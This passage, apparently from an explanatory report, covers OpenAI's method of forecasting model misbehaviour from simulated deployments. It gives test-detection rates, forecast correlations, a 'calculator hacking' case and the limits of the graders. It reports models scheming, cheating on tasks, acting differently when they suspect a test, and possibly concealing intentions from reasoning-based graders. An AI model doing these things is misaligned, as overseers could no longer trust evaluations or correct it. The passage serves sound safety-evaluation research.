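|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% |

The simulations look much more like real use than the traditional tests do. This removes an important reason for the model to behave differently, although similar detection rates don't prove that the behaviour is the same.

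The forecasts are a more direct check. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour category and model release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some of this correlation must arise because common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common. That would also explain why assuming no change did about as well. Applied retrospectively to GPT-5.1, the method would have revealed "calculator hacking", which was new in that model.

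To reproduce work done with tools, OpenAI had a language model imitate the tools' responses, then asked another model to pick the real run from pairs of one real and one imitated run. When the imitating model had little information, the other model picked the imitated run 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had the original run, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network access, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

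A successful forecast doesn't show that the graders are accurate. OpenAI used the same graders before and after release, so if they missed half of the cases both times, the forecast could match the measured rate perfectly while both were half the true rate. The graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception. If a new model concealed its intentions better, the graders would miss more cases, and the measured rate might fall.

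Real use also contains few examples of the rarest or most serious situations. Models may not yet do the high-stakes work in which some risks would arise, so there may be no conversations to copy. AISI also notes in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that a model given such work may reasonably suspect a test.
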